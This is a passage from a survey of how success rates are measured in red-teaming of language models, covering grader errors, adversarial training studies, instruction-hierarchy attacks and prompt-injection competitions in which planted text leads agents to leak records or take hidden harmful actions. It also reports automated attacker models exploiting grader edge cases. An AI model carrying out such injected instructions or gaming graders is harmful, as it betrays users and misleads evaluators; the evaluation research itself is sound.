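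The test also requires questions that have right answers, so it doesn't apply directly to a chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions. But the idea is easy to adapt by asking new readers whether anyone gets hurt in a story, without telling them that an attacker wrote it. Redwood did roughly this by not telling its labellers where the snippets came from.

### Programs and models as graders

Guo and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by using a short program to grade attempts. The program grades the same attempt the same way every time and costs almost nothing to run, so it can grade every attempt instead of a sample. The success rate therefore doesn't depend on which attempts the attackers chose to report.

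But a program applies the rule as coded, which may differ from what the rule was supposed to mean. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an automated attacker at OpenAI partly on tasks of this kind. One rule forbade emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the program that enforced it counted a response in Chinese as a violation. They report that their attacker models commonly exploited such ambiguous edge cases. An attacker rewarded for every recorded success has as much reason to find mistakes in the grader as in the model, and this presumably applies to people working for a bonus as well.

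Many failures are too varied for a program alone to check. In their prompt injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the model had carried out the harmful action and a language model to grade its final response. The language model scored the response from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, which always included whether the response concealed the attack from the user. An attack had to score above 7 on every criterion to count as successful. Thirty-two of the 41 scenarios used both graders, seven used only the program, and two used only the language model. The researchers didn't show the language model the text that the attacker had planted, which should have made it harder for that text to influence the verdict.

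The organisers based the pass mark of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. It may be sensible, but we don't know how much the number of successes depends on it. A fairly easy test would be to have people grade a few hundred responses that scored between 5 and 9 and see at what score their verdicts change.

Even a correctly graded success may not be repeatable. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, and many didn't work again. The original successes were still real, because the models had taken the harmful action. An organiser who treats a failed rerun as proof of a grading error will therefore discard real model failures. An attack that works half the time has a 25% chance of failing two reruns in a row. To find out whether the grader was right, someone has to look at the original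 response.

Wallace and colleagues reran human-written attacks from the same competition on GPT-5.6, a model that OpenAI had hardened with its automated attacker. The grader recorded one success, but they inspected it and found a grading error, so none of the attacks had succeeded. They also acknowledge that wrong labels, ambiguity or faulty rewards in their evaluations sometimes make a perfect score impossible for any model. Inspecting recorded successes can only lower the count, so someone also has to read attempts marked as failures to find successes that the grader missed.

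Missed successes may have been a larger problem in Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, in which some teams attacked coding assistants that other teams had built. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) report in *RedTWIZ* that their attacks in the first tournament had a 10.8% success rate according to a static analysis tool, which inspects code without running it. Their final success rate was 27.83%. Human annotators, who also labelled tournament conversations, probably account for much of the difference, because the challenge counted harmful explanations as well as harmful code, and a static analysis tool can't judge explanations in words.

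Horal and colleagues built graders from language models and tested them on labelled conversations. For harmful code, the most sensitive grader caught 98.8% of the real cases, but only 62.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. They preferred a grader that caught 75.0% of the real cases and whose flags were correct 88.2% of the time, because they used the verdicts to choose their next attacks and false alarms would have led them to pursue weaknesses that didn't exist. A developer who wants to know whether any harmful code got through might reasonably choose the more sensitive grader and pay people to check the responses it flags.

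### How grading errors change the success rate

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unsuccessful attempts that it wrongly flags. Together they determine the rate that the organiser will see:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

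true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts on a hardened model and 0.4% of them succeed. A grader catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 1% of the failed attempts as successes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Unsuccessful attempts | about 100 | about 9,860 | 9,960 |
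| Total | about 136 | about 9,864 | 10,000 |

The organiser sees a success rate of 1.36%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the flagged attempts are false alarms. The same grader would work well on a weak model. If 20% of attempts really succeeded, it would flag 1,880 attempts, only 80 of them wrongly. So a grader that is accurate on an unprotected model may still badly inflate the success rate on a hardened one.

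The second formula recovers the true rate of 0.4%, but only if the organiser knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. An assumed false-alarm rate of 0.8% gives an estimate of 62 successes instead of 40, 1.2% gives 18, and 1.4% gives a negative number. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points would require checking about 9,500 unsuccessful attempts by hand, almost as many as the exercise produced.

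Having people read the 136 flagged attempts is much easier. If they judge all of them correctly, they will confirm 36 successes, and dividing 36 by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives the correct total of 40. The sensitivity is harder to establish. A random sample of 500 unflagged attempts would contain on average only 0.2 of the four missed successes, so it would probably contain none. The organiser could instead test the grader on known failures, such as successful attacks on an earlier version of the model, although these may be more blatant and so easier to catch.

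False alarms inflate the success rate even more when it is measured per task. Guo and colleagues' workers averaged 52 attempts per task. With that many attempts, a grader with a false-alarm rate of 1% per attempt would wrongly record at least one success in about 41% of tasks, even if the model never failed (1 − 0.99^52, assuming independent errors). This is a strong reason to grade with a program where the task allows it, or to have a person confirm the attempt that decides each task's result.

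Horal and colleagues' results on harmful explanations show that real graders can be far less accurate than a hardened model requires. They tested three language models as graders on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so we can calculate each grader's false-alarm rate. The last column of the table applies the formula to a hypothetical model with a true success rate of 0.4%.

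| Grader | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 27.1% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 76.8% | 37.0% | 37.1% |

In each case, false alarms would make up almost all of the observed rate. About 85% of the explanations that LLaMA flagged in the balanced test were harmful, but at a true rate of 0.4%, only about 2% would be. These are older models, and the calculation is probably too pessimistic even for them, because a hardened model often refuses outright. A grader is less likely to mistake a refusal for a harmful explanation than to misjudge the sort of conversation in the test set. A developer would have to measure false alarms on the hardened model's own responses to check this.

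Strict grading causes the opposite error. In this test, Claude raised no false alarms but caught only 27.1% of real successes. With a grader like that, a true success rate of 10% would be measured as 2.7%. Checking the flagged cases would not reveal the problem, because all of them would be real. The organiser might then conclude that the model is robust when the grader had missed most of the successes.

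A narrow definition of success can have a similar effect even when the grader applies it perfectly. In the prompt injection competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, according to the program, and about 53% of those also met the language model's criteria, such as concealment. Only about 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions met those criteria. Attacks on it had a recorded success rate of 0.5%, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The stricter definition is reasonable for studying attacks that users don't notice, but the higher figure is a better measure of how often the model can be made to do harm.

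A strict grader probably distorts comparisons between models, because the failures that survive hardening are more ambiguous and the grader rejects a larger share of them. Suppose hardening cuts the true success rate from 20% to 4%, and the grader accepts 90% of successful attempts before hardening but only 50% after. The observed rate falls from 18% to 2%, so a fivefold improvement looks like a ninefold one. The organiser could mix attempts on both versions together, hide which version each came from, and have people grade a sample as clear failures, borderline failures or unsuccessful attempts. Reporting clear and borderline failures separately would show whether hardening had made failures rarer or just harder to agree on.

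## Success rates against models already trained on attacks, 2021 to 2022

Researchers first measured how much harder adversarial training makes models to break by testing small language models that newer systems have long since surpassed, so the success rates are a poor guide to how often people can break a current model. The comparisons within each experiment are still more useful. Researchers compared similar attackers' success against a weaker and a stronger model, or compared attackers' success against the same model when they had more or less help.

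### The baseline from Adversarial NLI

The earliest figures come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave Mechanical Turk workers a passage and one of these three labels, and asked them to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would label wrongly. After each try, the workers saw the probability the model gave each label. They stopped when the model made a mistake or when they reached the limit of five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people checked each claimed failure, and a third broke ties. The researchers then trained a stronger model, partly on the workers' statements, and began another round.

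| Round | Claimed failures | Validated failures | Mean tries | Mean time per validated failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3, all passages | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.4 | 337 seconds |

Both percentages are shares of all the statements collected. The validated rate rose slightly in round 3 because the researchers added news, fiction, transcripts and other sources. It kept falling on Wikipedia passages, the only kind used in the first two rounds. Workers produced one validated failure for every 5.5 statements in round 1, every 12 in round 2 and every 14 on the Wikipedia passages of round 3. The mean number of tries is lower than these figures because workers gave up on a passage when they reached the limit on tries. That limit also doubled, which explains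 some of the increase in the mean from 3.4 to 6.4.

Adversarial training doesn't account for all of the drop. The target in round 1 was BERT, a language model from 2018. In later rounds it was RoBERTa, a stronger model, which was also trained on more non-adversarial data. RoBERTa without any adversarial training labelled 54.0% of the round 1 test statements correctly, although BERT had mislabelled every one of them. Adding the round 1 data to its training raised this to 68.7%. So the better model would probably have lowered the success rate a good deal by itself. The later targets were also groups of RoBERTa models, and the program picked one at random each turn so that workers couldn't rely on the quirks of a single model. However, the researchers raised the pay as the rounds became harder, which should have helped the attackers.

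Checkers confirmed 62% of claimed failures in round 1 but only 49% in round 2, which fits the pattern of claims becoming more doubtful as models improve. Validation seems to have removed most of the doubtful claims. An expert reviewed 500 validated failures from each round and found only 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable, with no increase in later rounds.

Nie and colleagues point out that a falling error rate shows a better model only if the annotators are equally good and the passages equally difficult. They couldn't guarantee either condition because their rounds took place one after another, with different passages and pay. A later experiment came closer to meeting these conditions by testing four models side by side.

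### Training on synthetic questions

Adversarial training needs successful attacks, and people write them slowly. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues used a program to write more. They started with about 87,600 ordinary questions from SQuAD, a standard collection, and 30,000 adversarial questions that crowdworkers had written to fool three earlier models. Each question was about a Wikipedia passage, and its answer was text taken directly from that passage.

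The program produced new questions in four steps:

1. It took a passage from Wikipedia.
2. A model picked out stretches of text that might be the answer to a question.
3. A second model wrote a question for each of these answers, having learned from 10,000 of the ordinary questions and all the adversarial ones.
4. Six question-answering models, trained from different random starting points, tried to answer the question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the program kept the question unchanged. Failing that, if at least two agreed on another answer, the program recorded that one as correct. It discarded the rest.

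The researchers read 30 questions from the third step and judged 28 valid. The checking in the fourth step still made a large difference. A model trained only on synthetic questions scored 32.8 out of 100 on the hardest human-written adversarial questions without the checking, and 45.9 with the checking and a stricter choice of answers.

It's a little surprising that this worked so well, since the fourth step keeps many questions that existing models can already answer. The benefit may come more from the number and variety of the questions than from their difficulty. The program made 314,811 questions from the SQuAD passages alone, about ten times as many adversarial questions as the crowdworkers wrote. The researchers trained a model first on these and then on the human-written questions. For another version, they added 1.5 million synthetic questions about other Wikipedia passages.

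Crowdworkers then attacked four models. The first was trained only on ordinary questions, the second also on the human-written adversarial ones, and the other two on synthetic questions as well. The researchers assigned each worker to a model using a code calculated from the worker's identifier, which made the assignment effectively random. Workers didn't know which model they had. They earned $0.20 per question and a $0.50 bonus for each validated failure. Each could write at most 50 questions, so that a few prolific workers wouldn't dominate the results. An expert checked every claimed failure. The researchers didn't check the questions the model answered correctly, because all 50 in a sample had been valid.

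| Training data | Workers | Questions | Time per question | Validated model error rate | Average per worker | Time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 33 | 705 | 97.4 s | 21.4% | 20.7% | 7.6 min |
| Plus human-written adversarial questions | 40 | 798 | 95.9 s | 15.5% | 17.6% | 10.3 min |
| Plus 314,811 synthetic questions | 32 | 820 | 112.6 s | 6.7% | 8.8% | 28.0 min |
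| Plus 1.5 million more synthetic questions | 30 | 769 | 85.2 s | 9.2% | 12.3% | 15.4 min |

The last column is the time per question divided by the validated model error rate. For the ordinary model, for example, 97.4 seconds divided by 0.214 is 455 seconds, or about 7.6 minutes. Workers needed nearly four times as long, 28 minutes per failure, against the most robust model, because its error rate was about a third of the ordinary model's and they spent more time on each question.

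The paper's headline error rate for the most robust model is 8.8%. This is the average of the model's error rates against each of the 32 workers, with every worker counted equally. Pooling all the questions gives 6.7%, but then someone who wrote 50 questions counts ten times as much as someone who wrote five. Suppose one worker fools the model with 2 of 50 questions and another with 1 of 5. The pooled rate is 3 out of 55, or 5.5%, while the average of 4% and 20% is 12%. The average for the most robust model could exceed the pooled rate only because workers who wrote fewer questions tended to succeed more often. Perhaps the workers who wrote many questions hurried, or those who wrote few left after an early success.

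The pooled rate is right for calculating time per failure because it reflects the total work done. Using 8.8% instead would give 21 minutes. The average per worker better estimates how well a typical attacker does, although it gives a lot of weight to people who wrote only five questions, for whom one success adds 20 percentage points.

The difference between the second and third models is large enough to be convincing. Workers fooled the second with about 124 of 798 questions and the third with about 55 of 820. Whether the additional 1.5 million synthetic questions made the model worse is less certain. The gap between 6.7% and 9.2% is fewer than 20 failures, and questions by the same person aren't independent. With about 30 workers per model, a few skilled people could account for the gap.

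The bonus may also have exaggerated the robustness of the most robust model. At the observed speeds and success rates, someone attacking the ordinary model earned about $11.35 an hour, and someone attacking the most robust one about $7.50. A worker who stopped trying and wrote one easy question a minute would have made $12 an hour. Still, workers attacking the most robust model don't seem to have given up in large numbers, since they spent longer on each question than any other group.

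The improvement looked smaller on fixed tests. Training on synthetic questions raised scores on the existing collections of adversarial questions by only about two to five points out of 100. The two models with synthetic training scored almost the same on these collections, even though people fooled one of them more often. The researchers infer that fixed tests may underestimate gains in robustness against live attackers. Alternatively, the synthetic training may have fixed the kinds of failure that crowdworkers find in a couple of minutes and left most of the harder ones.

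### Suggestions from another model

Largely the same team later gave a stronger model, ELECTRA, the same kind of training. It had the best results on Dynabench, a research platform where people attack models live. Workers attacked this model in *Models in the Loop*, and the validated model error rate was 1.86% despite the bonus. They took 81 minutes (4,863 seconds) per failure, far longer than the 28 minutes for the best of the earlier models, even allowing for differences in procedure. Bartolo and colleagues attribute the lower error rate mainly to ELECTRA being more robust and to stricter checking of the workers' questions. Three people judged each question, though they agreed only moderately (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

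The researchers then gave other workers a language model as an assistant. After a worker highlighted an answer in the passage, the assistant suggested a question, which the worker could accept, edit or ignore. The researchers varied the assistant's training data and how it chose its suggestions. Depending on the version, it suggested the questions to which it assigned the highest probability, those that the target model answered worst, or those on which the target was least confident. Some versions also suggested the answer.

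| Assistance | Validated model error rate | Time per failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86% | 81 minutes |
| Suggested questions (nine versions) | 2.25% to 6.30% | 58 to 21 minutes |
| Suggested questions and answers (six versions) | 2.90% to 9.53% | 37 to 11 minutes |

All 16 conditions used the same target model and drew workers from the same pool. The best assistance raised the error rate fivefold and cut the time per failure by a factor of seven. A developer who had run only the unassisted test could have accurately reported that people fooled the model less than 2% of the time, but would have learned little about how many failures someone with slightly better tools could find.

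The success rate depended most on how the assistant chose its suggestions. With an assistant trained on adversarial questions, workers fooled the target 3.09% of the time when they saw the most likely questions and 6.30% when they saw those that the target had answered worst. In the second case, a program had already done much of the searching. Many of the questions it found were presumably faulty, because a model can also give a wrong answer when a question makes no sense. Workers had to recognise a promising question and turn it into a fair one.

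In the same experiment, unassisted workers who weren't trying to fool the model did so 0.63% of the time. Suggestions chosen for likelihood left the rate almost unchanged at 0.62%, but suggestions that the model had answered badly raised it to 4.02%, more than twice the rate of unassisted workers who were trying to fool it for a bonus. This suggests that an organiser who wants more failures may do better to improve the attackers' tools than to increase their bonus, although the experiment didn't vary the size of the bonus.

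Workers got this benefit without relying on the assistant much. They asked for an average of 0.67 to 0.91 suggestions per question, depending on the version, so they must have written many questions without asking for one. The figures for individual versions are less precise than they look, because the researchers collected only about 2,000 valid questions in each condition, and an error rate of 1.86% corresponds to about 40 failures. The best versions clearly improved on no assistance, but small differences between versions could be due to chance.

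### The injury filter

Redwood's contractors had similar help, on a task where each success took much longer. Their target was a classifier that read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and estimated the probability that the fourth introduced an injury. Ziegler and colleagues attacked it in three rounds, adding the results to the training data each time:

- In the first round, contractors wrote stories by hand. This produced 1,492 examples for training.
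- In the second, GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased the successful stories, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the filter failed to reject. This produced 12,514 examples.
- In the third, contractors rewrote stories with a special tool, which produced 4,904 examples.

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the filter's estimate. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that would lower the estimate most. Contractors could also type whatever they wanted.

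The researchers trained all four versions of the filter (the original and one after each round) on the same number of examples, removing an ordinary example for each adversarial one they added. Any improvement therefore came from the kind of data, not the amount.

For the final test, the researchers put the four versions in a random order for each contractor, who attacked a different one each day without knowing which it was. The test lasted 14 days, so everyone spent at least three days on each version. The random order prevented practice from favouring one version, and a whole day was long enough to learn a version's particular weaknesses. The researchers equalised the time spent on each version instead of the number of successes, because stopping at a fixed number of successes could have made the result depend on which contractors happened to be good at attacking which version. Contractors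 clocked in and out, and the system clocked them out after five minutes without activity.

A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool. The table gives the average time per success, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| Filter after three rounds | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

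Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed, with or without the tool. Without the tool, the estimate is much less precise (2.2 times as long, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5), so the 44 minutes could easily have been half an hour or a little over an hour. The tool made contractors 1.5 times as fast against the original filter and 1.7 times as fast against the hardened one, a modest gain compared with the sevenfold one from the best question-writing assistant. One reason may be that Redwood's contractors already had good feedback without the tool, because they could check the filter's estimate as they wrote. They also said that working without the tool was much more frustrating, which could matter over a longer exercise.

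The contractors' successful attacks on the hardened filter worked nearly as well against the earlier versions. Adversarial training had therefore removed some of the original failures without creating many new ones, and the contractors were finding the original failures that remained.

Part of the filter's strength came from its threshold. During training, a contractor could submit a story once the filter put the probability of injury below 5%. In the final test, the probability had to be below about 0.2%. At that threshold, the filter also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. These rejections mattered little here because the story generator could write another continuation, but they would matter more for a model that has to answer every question.

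This makes it hard to rank the filter against the other models. Nate Thomas, a co-author of the paper, agreed in an online discussion that Adversarial NLI and Dynabench were the right work to compare it with, but said the one Dynabench model he had tried, which classified the sentiment of a text, seemed substantially less robust than the filter. The times per failure partly support him. Even the original filter took 20 minutes to fool, compared with about six for the later models in Adversarial NLI. But the ELECTRA model took 81 minutes, nearly twice as long as the hardened filter, and it had to give an answer every time. Its attackers spent about a minute on each question and could submit questions that didn't fool it, whereas Redwood's contractors kept revising until they succeeded. The ratio of times between two models in the same experiment is easier to interpret. It was about 1.7 for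 the Wikipedia passages in Adversarial NLI, 3.7 for the question-answering models and 2 for the filter.

### Ordinary stories and Redwood's retrospective

The four versions of the filter missed about the same number of injuries in ordinary stories, even though contractors took different amounts of time to break them. Ziegler and colleagues had people label 100,033 new continuations, and each version missed only two or three of the 2,447 that contained injuries. By itself, this test showed no measurable benefit from three rounds of adversarial training.

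The researchers also estimated how often an injury would get through the filter in use, with the generator trying again after each rejection. The estimate was 3.0 per 100,000 stories for the original filter (interval 0 to 7.0) and 2.2 for the final one (0 to 5.6). The intervals overlap almost completely, and the researchers warn that they are probably too narrow, because with so few misses the test could easily have overlooked rare cases that count heavily in the estimate. All four versions were so reliable on ordinary stories that even 100,000 labelled examples contained almost no failures to compare. Attackers produced many more failures for the same amount of work, so the time they took could show a difference between versions.

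The meaning of that difference is less clear. Ziegler, writing as dmz, kept the measured times in his September 2022 retrospective but revised the interpretation of them. He regretted that Redwood's first announcement had given a misleading impression of success, and Redwood added a note to the announcement saying so.

He also suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the filter learning to recognise the style of the stories these particular attacks produced. If so, it had not become much better at identifying injuries. Contractors who kept attacking in the same style would take longer to succeed, as they did, but the filter could still be just as vulnerable to someone who wrote differently.

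Analysis after the paper gave this suspicion some support. With the threshold at 50%, the filter classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted stories as harmless, although people had found injuries in most stories of this kind. It had evidently not learned to identify injuries with any confidence. Its success against such attacks depended on the strict threshold, which rejected a story even if the filter gave it only a small probability of containing an injury. dmz blamed this partly on the model's small size, saying it couldn't learn much from about 6,000 examples.

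He didn't conclude that adversarial training had failed in general, because the team's choices could explain the result. The team had updated the filter only once while contractors were using the tool, so they could keep repeating tactics that worked instead of having to find new ones. The training data also contained few blatant injuries, so he proposed rewarding contractors for finding the most blatant failures. This would probably lower the success rate at first, even if the model stayed the same, because blatant failures are harder to find than debatable ones.

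## Success rates against language models of 2025 and 2026

Guo and colleagues ran the closest recent counterpart to Redwood's test by having ordinary paid workers attack hardened language models. The models had to respect an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of whose instructions take priority. The system message, in which the model's provider sets its rules, ranks highest, followed by messages from the developer who builds a product with the model, messages from the user, and text the model reads through a tool such as a search engine. The model should ignore a lower-ranking message that conflicts with a higher-ranking one.

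### Paid workers against a hardened model

In each task, a higher-ranking message gave the model a rule, such as avoiding certain words, answering only in a particular data format, or including one word in every response. The worker wrote a lower-ranking message and succeeded if the model then broke the rule. Guo and colleagues chose rules that are easy to follow, so that a failure would show a problem with the hierarchy rather than with the model's general ability.

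There were 19 types of rule and three targets:

- GPT-5-Mini without any added safeguard
- the hardened version, which had trained against a program that kept revising its attacks
- the hardened version with a monitor, in which the same model also checked each response, and an attack failed if the check found a violation

The table gives the results. The numbers of broken tasks and total attempts follow from the published averages.

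| Target | Tasks | Tasks broken | Success per task | Attempts per task | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 98 | 36.2% | 32.8 | about 8,900 |
| Hardened | 265 | 31 | 11.7% | 52.4 | about 13,900 |
| Hardened, with monitor | 268 | 19 | 7.1% | 43.1 | about 11,500 |

Hardening clearly helped, although the 11.7% success rate is based on only 31 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 16%. The evidence that the monitor helped is weaker. The difference between 31 and 19 broken tasks could be chance (a simple test gives p ≈ 0.07), and that test treats tasks by the same worker as independent, which they aren't.

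Workers also made about nine fewer attempts per task against the monitored model than against the hardened model alone. With as many attempts and the same success rate per attempt, they would have broken about 8.6% of tasks instead of 7.1%. The monitored model was the hardest to break, so some workers may have given up on it sooner, which is another reason not to treat the number of attempts as a measure of effort.

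The published success rates per attempt are 1.5% for the original model, 0.4% for the hardened model and 0.2% for the monitored one. The first two don't match the other columns. For the hardened model, 11.7% divided by 52.4 attempts is 0.22%, about half the published rate. The same division gives 1.1% for the original model and 0.16% for the monitored one, which rounds to the published 0.2%. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they calculated these rates.

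Two explanations fit the data. The rate may be an average of the rates for each task. If one worker succeeds on the tenth attempt and another fails a hundred times, the average of 10% and 0% is 5%, even though only one of the 110 attempts (0.9%) succeeded. Alternatively, workers may have continued after their first success, so that some tasks produced several. A rate of 0.4% would then mean about 55 successes across the 31 broken tasks.

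Dividing all attempts by the number of broken tasks avoids this problem. Workers made about 91 attempts for each task they broke on the original model, 448 on the hardened one and 608 on the monitored one. By this measure, hardening made the model five times as hard to break, compared with three times by the success rate per task. The measures differ because workers made more attempts per task against the hardened model.

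It's also unclear which tasks the results leave out. With ten tasks each, 127 workers would have had 1,270, but the table covers only 804, and Guo and colleagues don't explain what happened to the rest. If workers skipped tasks that looked hopeless, the published success rates are too high. If they ran out of time, the rates may be about right.

The 19 types of rule come from the same collection the hardened model had trained on, so workers might have succeeded more often with new kinds of rule. Many of the failures were also harmless, and an answer in the wrong format counted the same as a leaked PIN, so the 11.7% isn't a rate of dangerous behaviour.

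Still, the live workers found weaknesses that a fixed test might have missed. On OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injection attacks, the original model resisted 44% and the hardened model resisted essentially all, so a developer relying on that test would have found almost no remaining weaknesses. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the earlier finding that models with similar scores on fixed questions can differ in how well they resist live attackers.

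### Two open competitions

The largest exercises with human attackers in this period were open competitions on a platform run by Gray Swan. In the first, from 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 language models acting as agents that could use simulated tools to look up records or make purchases. The organisers released 44 scenarios in four weekly waves. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and entrants had to get it to disclose the records of somebody other than the current user. Entrants could attack through the chat or plant text in material the agent would read.

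Gray Swan (2025) published chat and success counts for each model, which add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats, or 3.46%. Success rates by model ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B.

Other accounts of the same competition give different percentages. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports 60,000 violations in more than two million chats, which is at most 3%, but describes this as one in 25, or 4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average success rate of 12.7%, with 5.7% for attacks through the chat and 27.1% for planted text. No model failed in more than 6.49% of chats, so the 12.7% can't be a share of chats. The paper defines this rate as a share of user sessions, and perhaps one session could include several chats. Gray Swan's figures are the safest to quote because they come with both counts.

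The second competition, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, lasted three weeks and had a prize pool of $40,000. Its 464 entrants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, using only planted text. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing the attack to the user. Eighteen scenarios involved calling tools, 15 involved coding, and eight involved operating a computer through its screen. The organisers treated the first four scenarios as a pilot and excluded them from the success rates by model.

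The competition's overall success rate was 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission. Entrants chose which attempts to submit, so the rate per submission depends partly on how well they judged their own work. Against an equally vulnerable model, an entrant who submitted only obvious successes could have a rate near 100%, while one who submitted everything would have a rate of about 3%. About seven in eight submissions failed, which suggests that entrants often submitted just in case, or couldn't tell whether a response would satisfy the graders. The rate per attempt doesn't depend as much on what entrants chose to submit, but it counts a successful attack as a failure if the entrant never submitted it.

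Success rates also varied by type of agent. Attempts succeeded 4.82% of the time against tool-calling agents, 3.13% against computer-use agents and 2.51% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training. A competition with a larger share of coding scenarios would probably have reported a lower overall rate for the same models.

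The most and least robust models show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 12,000 | 19,600 |
| Success per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success when researchers replayed attacks | 2.5% | 45% |

Attempts to break Gemini succeeded 17 times as often as attempts to break Claude, but Gemini failed in less than three times as many scenarios. The second ratio has little room to grow because entrants broke Gemini in every scenario. The success rate per attempt is therefore better for distinguishing between weak models, while the number of scenarios in which a model fails is more informative about a strong one. Entrants broke Claude in over a third of the scenarios they tried, so its failures were more widespread than its average rate of 0.5% might suggest.

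The last row comes from a later test, in which Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Most models failed far more often than in the competition, because every attack had already worked on at least one model. But only 44 of the attacks had originally broken Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 344 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those 44 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had originally broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A replay test made mostly of attacks on weak models is therefore likely to make a strong model look more robust than it is.

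Replaying attacks from the 2025 competition gave even higher success rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that a single attack from a selected set made models violate their rules on 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, and with ten attacks the rate was close to 100% for most models. Two of the models that failed had not been in the competition. A rate of 3.46% over all attempts may reassure a developer whose attackers have to devise their own attacks, but it is little reassurance once successful attacks are circulating.

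Dziemian and colleagues warn against using their success rates to measure security in deployment. They call the results an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to a single planted message, because entrants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. This is reasonable with respect to what attackers know, but more skilled or persistent attackers could still succeed more often. The researchers also asked developers to switch off any additional filters, so the results describe the models, not the products built around them.

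CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped with the analysis and is more positive. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions because attackers adapt to the target, and suggests that differences between models can help users choose among them. The two positions are compatible if users look at the ranking and ignore the absolute numbers, though the ranking may also depend on who entered and where they spent their time.

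### Who enters and what they attack

Guo and colleagues gave their workers set tasks, but competition entrants could move freely between models and scenarios, so the competition's overall success rate depends partly on how entrants divided their time.

In the 2026 competition, the 50 most active users accounted for about 88% of the activity. They made about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the other 414. So although 464 people entered, the result mostly reflects the ideas of these 50, a group smaller than OpenAI's paid workforce. Most individual models also had only 130 to 160 different attackers.

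The share was about 88% for attempts, submissions and successes. If the same people led all three lists, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else. A repeat without them might then give a similar success rate, but with far fewer successes and probably fewer broken scenarios. They may still have been more skilled than the others, because someone who persists for thousands of attempts may well be working on the targets that others gave up on.

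The 2025 leaderboard shows even more clearly that the average success rate is a poor measure of the best attackers. The top five each had exactly 924 unique successes. This is 22 models times 42 behaviours (and also 21 times 44), so they had probably broken every available combination, and Gray Swan had to rank them by speed. The top ten, about 0.5% of entrants, had 8,955 successes, or about 14% of the total. For a developer worried about a determined expert, the five apparently perfect scores matter much more than the 3.46% average.

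Entrants in 2025 could choose which models to attack, and they attacked the strongest ones most. The two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest success rates and received the most chats, 110,089 and 118,905, while Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, received 76,228. One possible reason is that the main leaderboard counted a success against the same model and behaviour only once, so ambitious entrants had to move on to harder combinations.

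The uneven number of chats per model had little effect on the overall rate, which rises only from 3.46% to 3.65% when every model gets equal weight. Free choice may have affected the rates for individual models more, since models with more chats didn't necessarily face the same people or scenarios as the others.

The 2026 competition limited these problems by hiding the models' real names. Each entrant saw a different set of invented names in alphabetical order, with the first selected by default. This prevented entrants from choosing a model because of its bad reputation, though they could still learn which models were easy to break and concentrate on those. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's success rate and the number of people who attacked it, which is some evidence that the ranking reflects the models. The attackers' skill could still have differed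 between models, because two groups of 150 can contain very different people.

The organisers added OpenAI's o3 towards the end of the 2025 competition, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have raised the success rate of attacks against it, which was 2.50%. By then entrants had practised for weeks and had attacks ready to try. A fair comparison would set o3's rate against the rates for other models over the same final days.

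### Contests that count people

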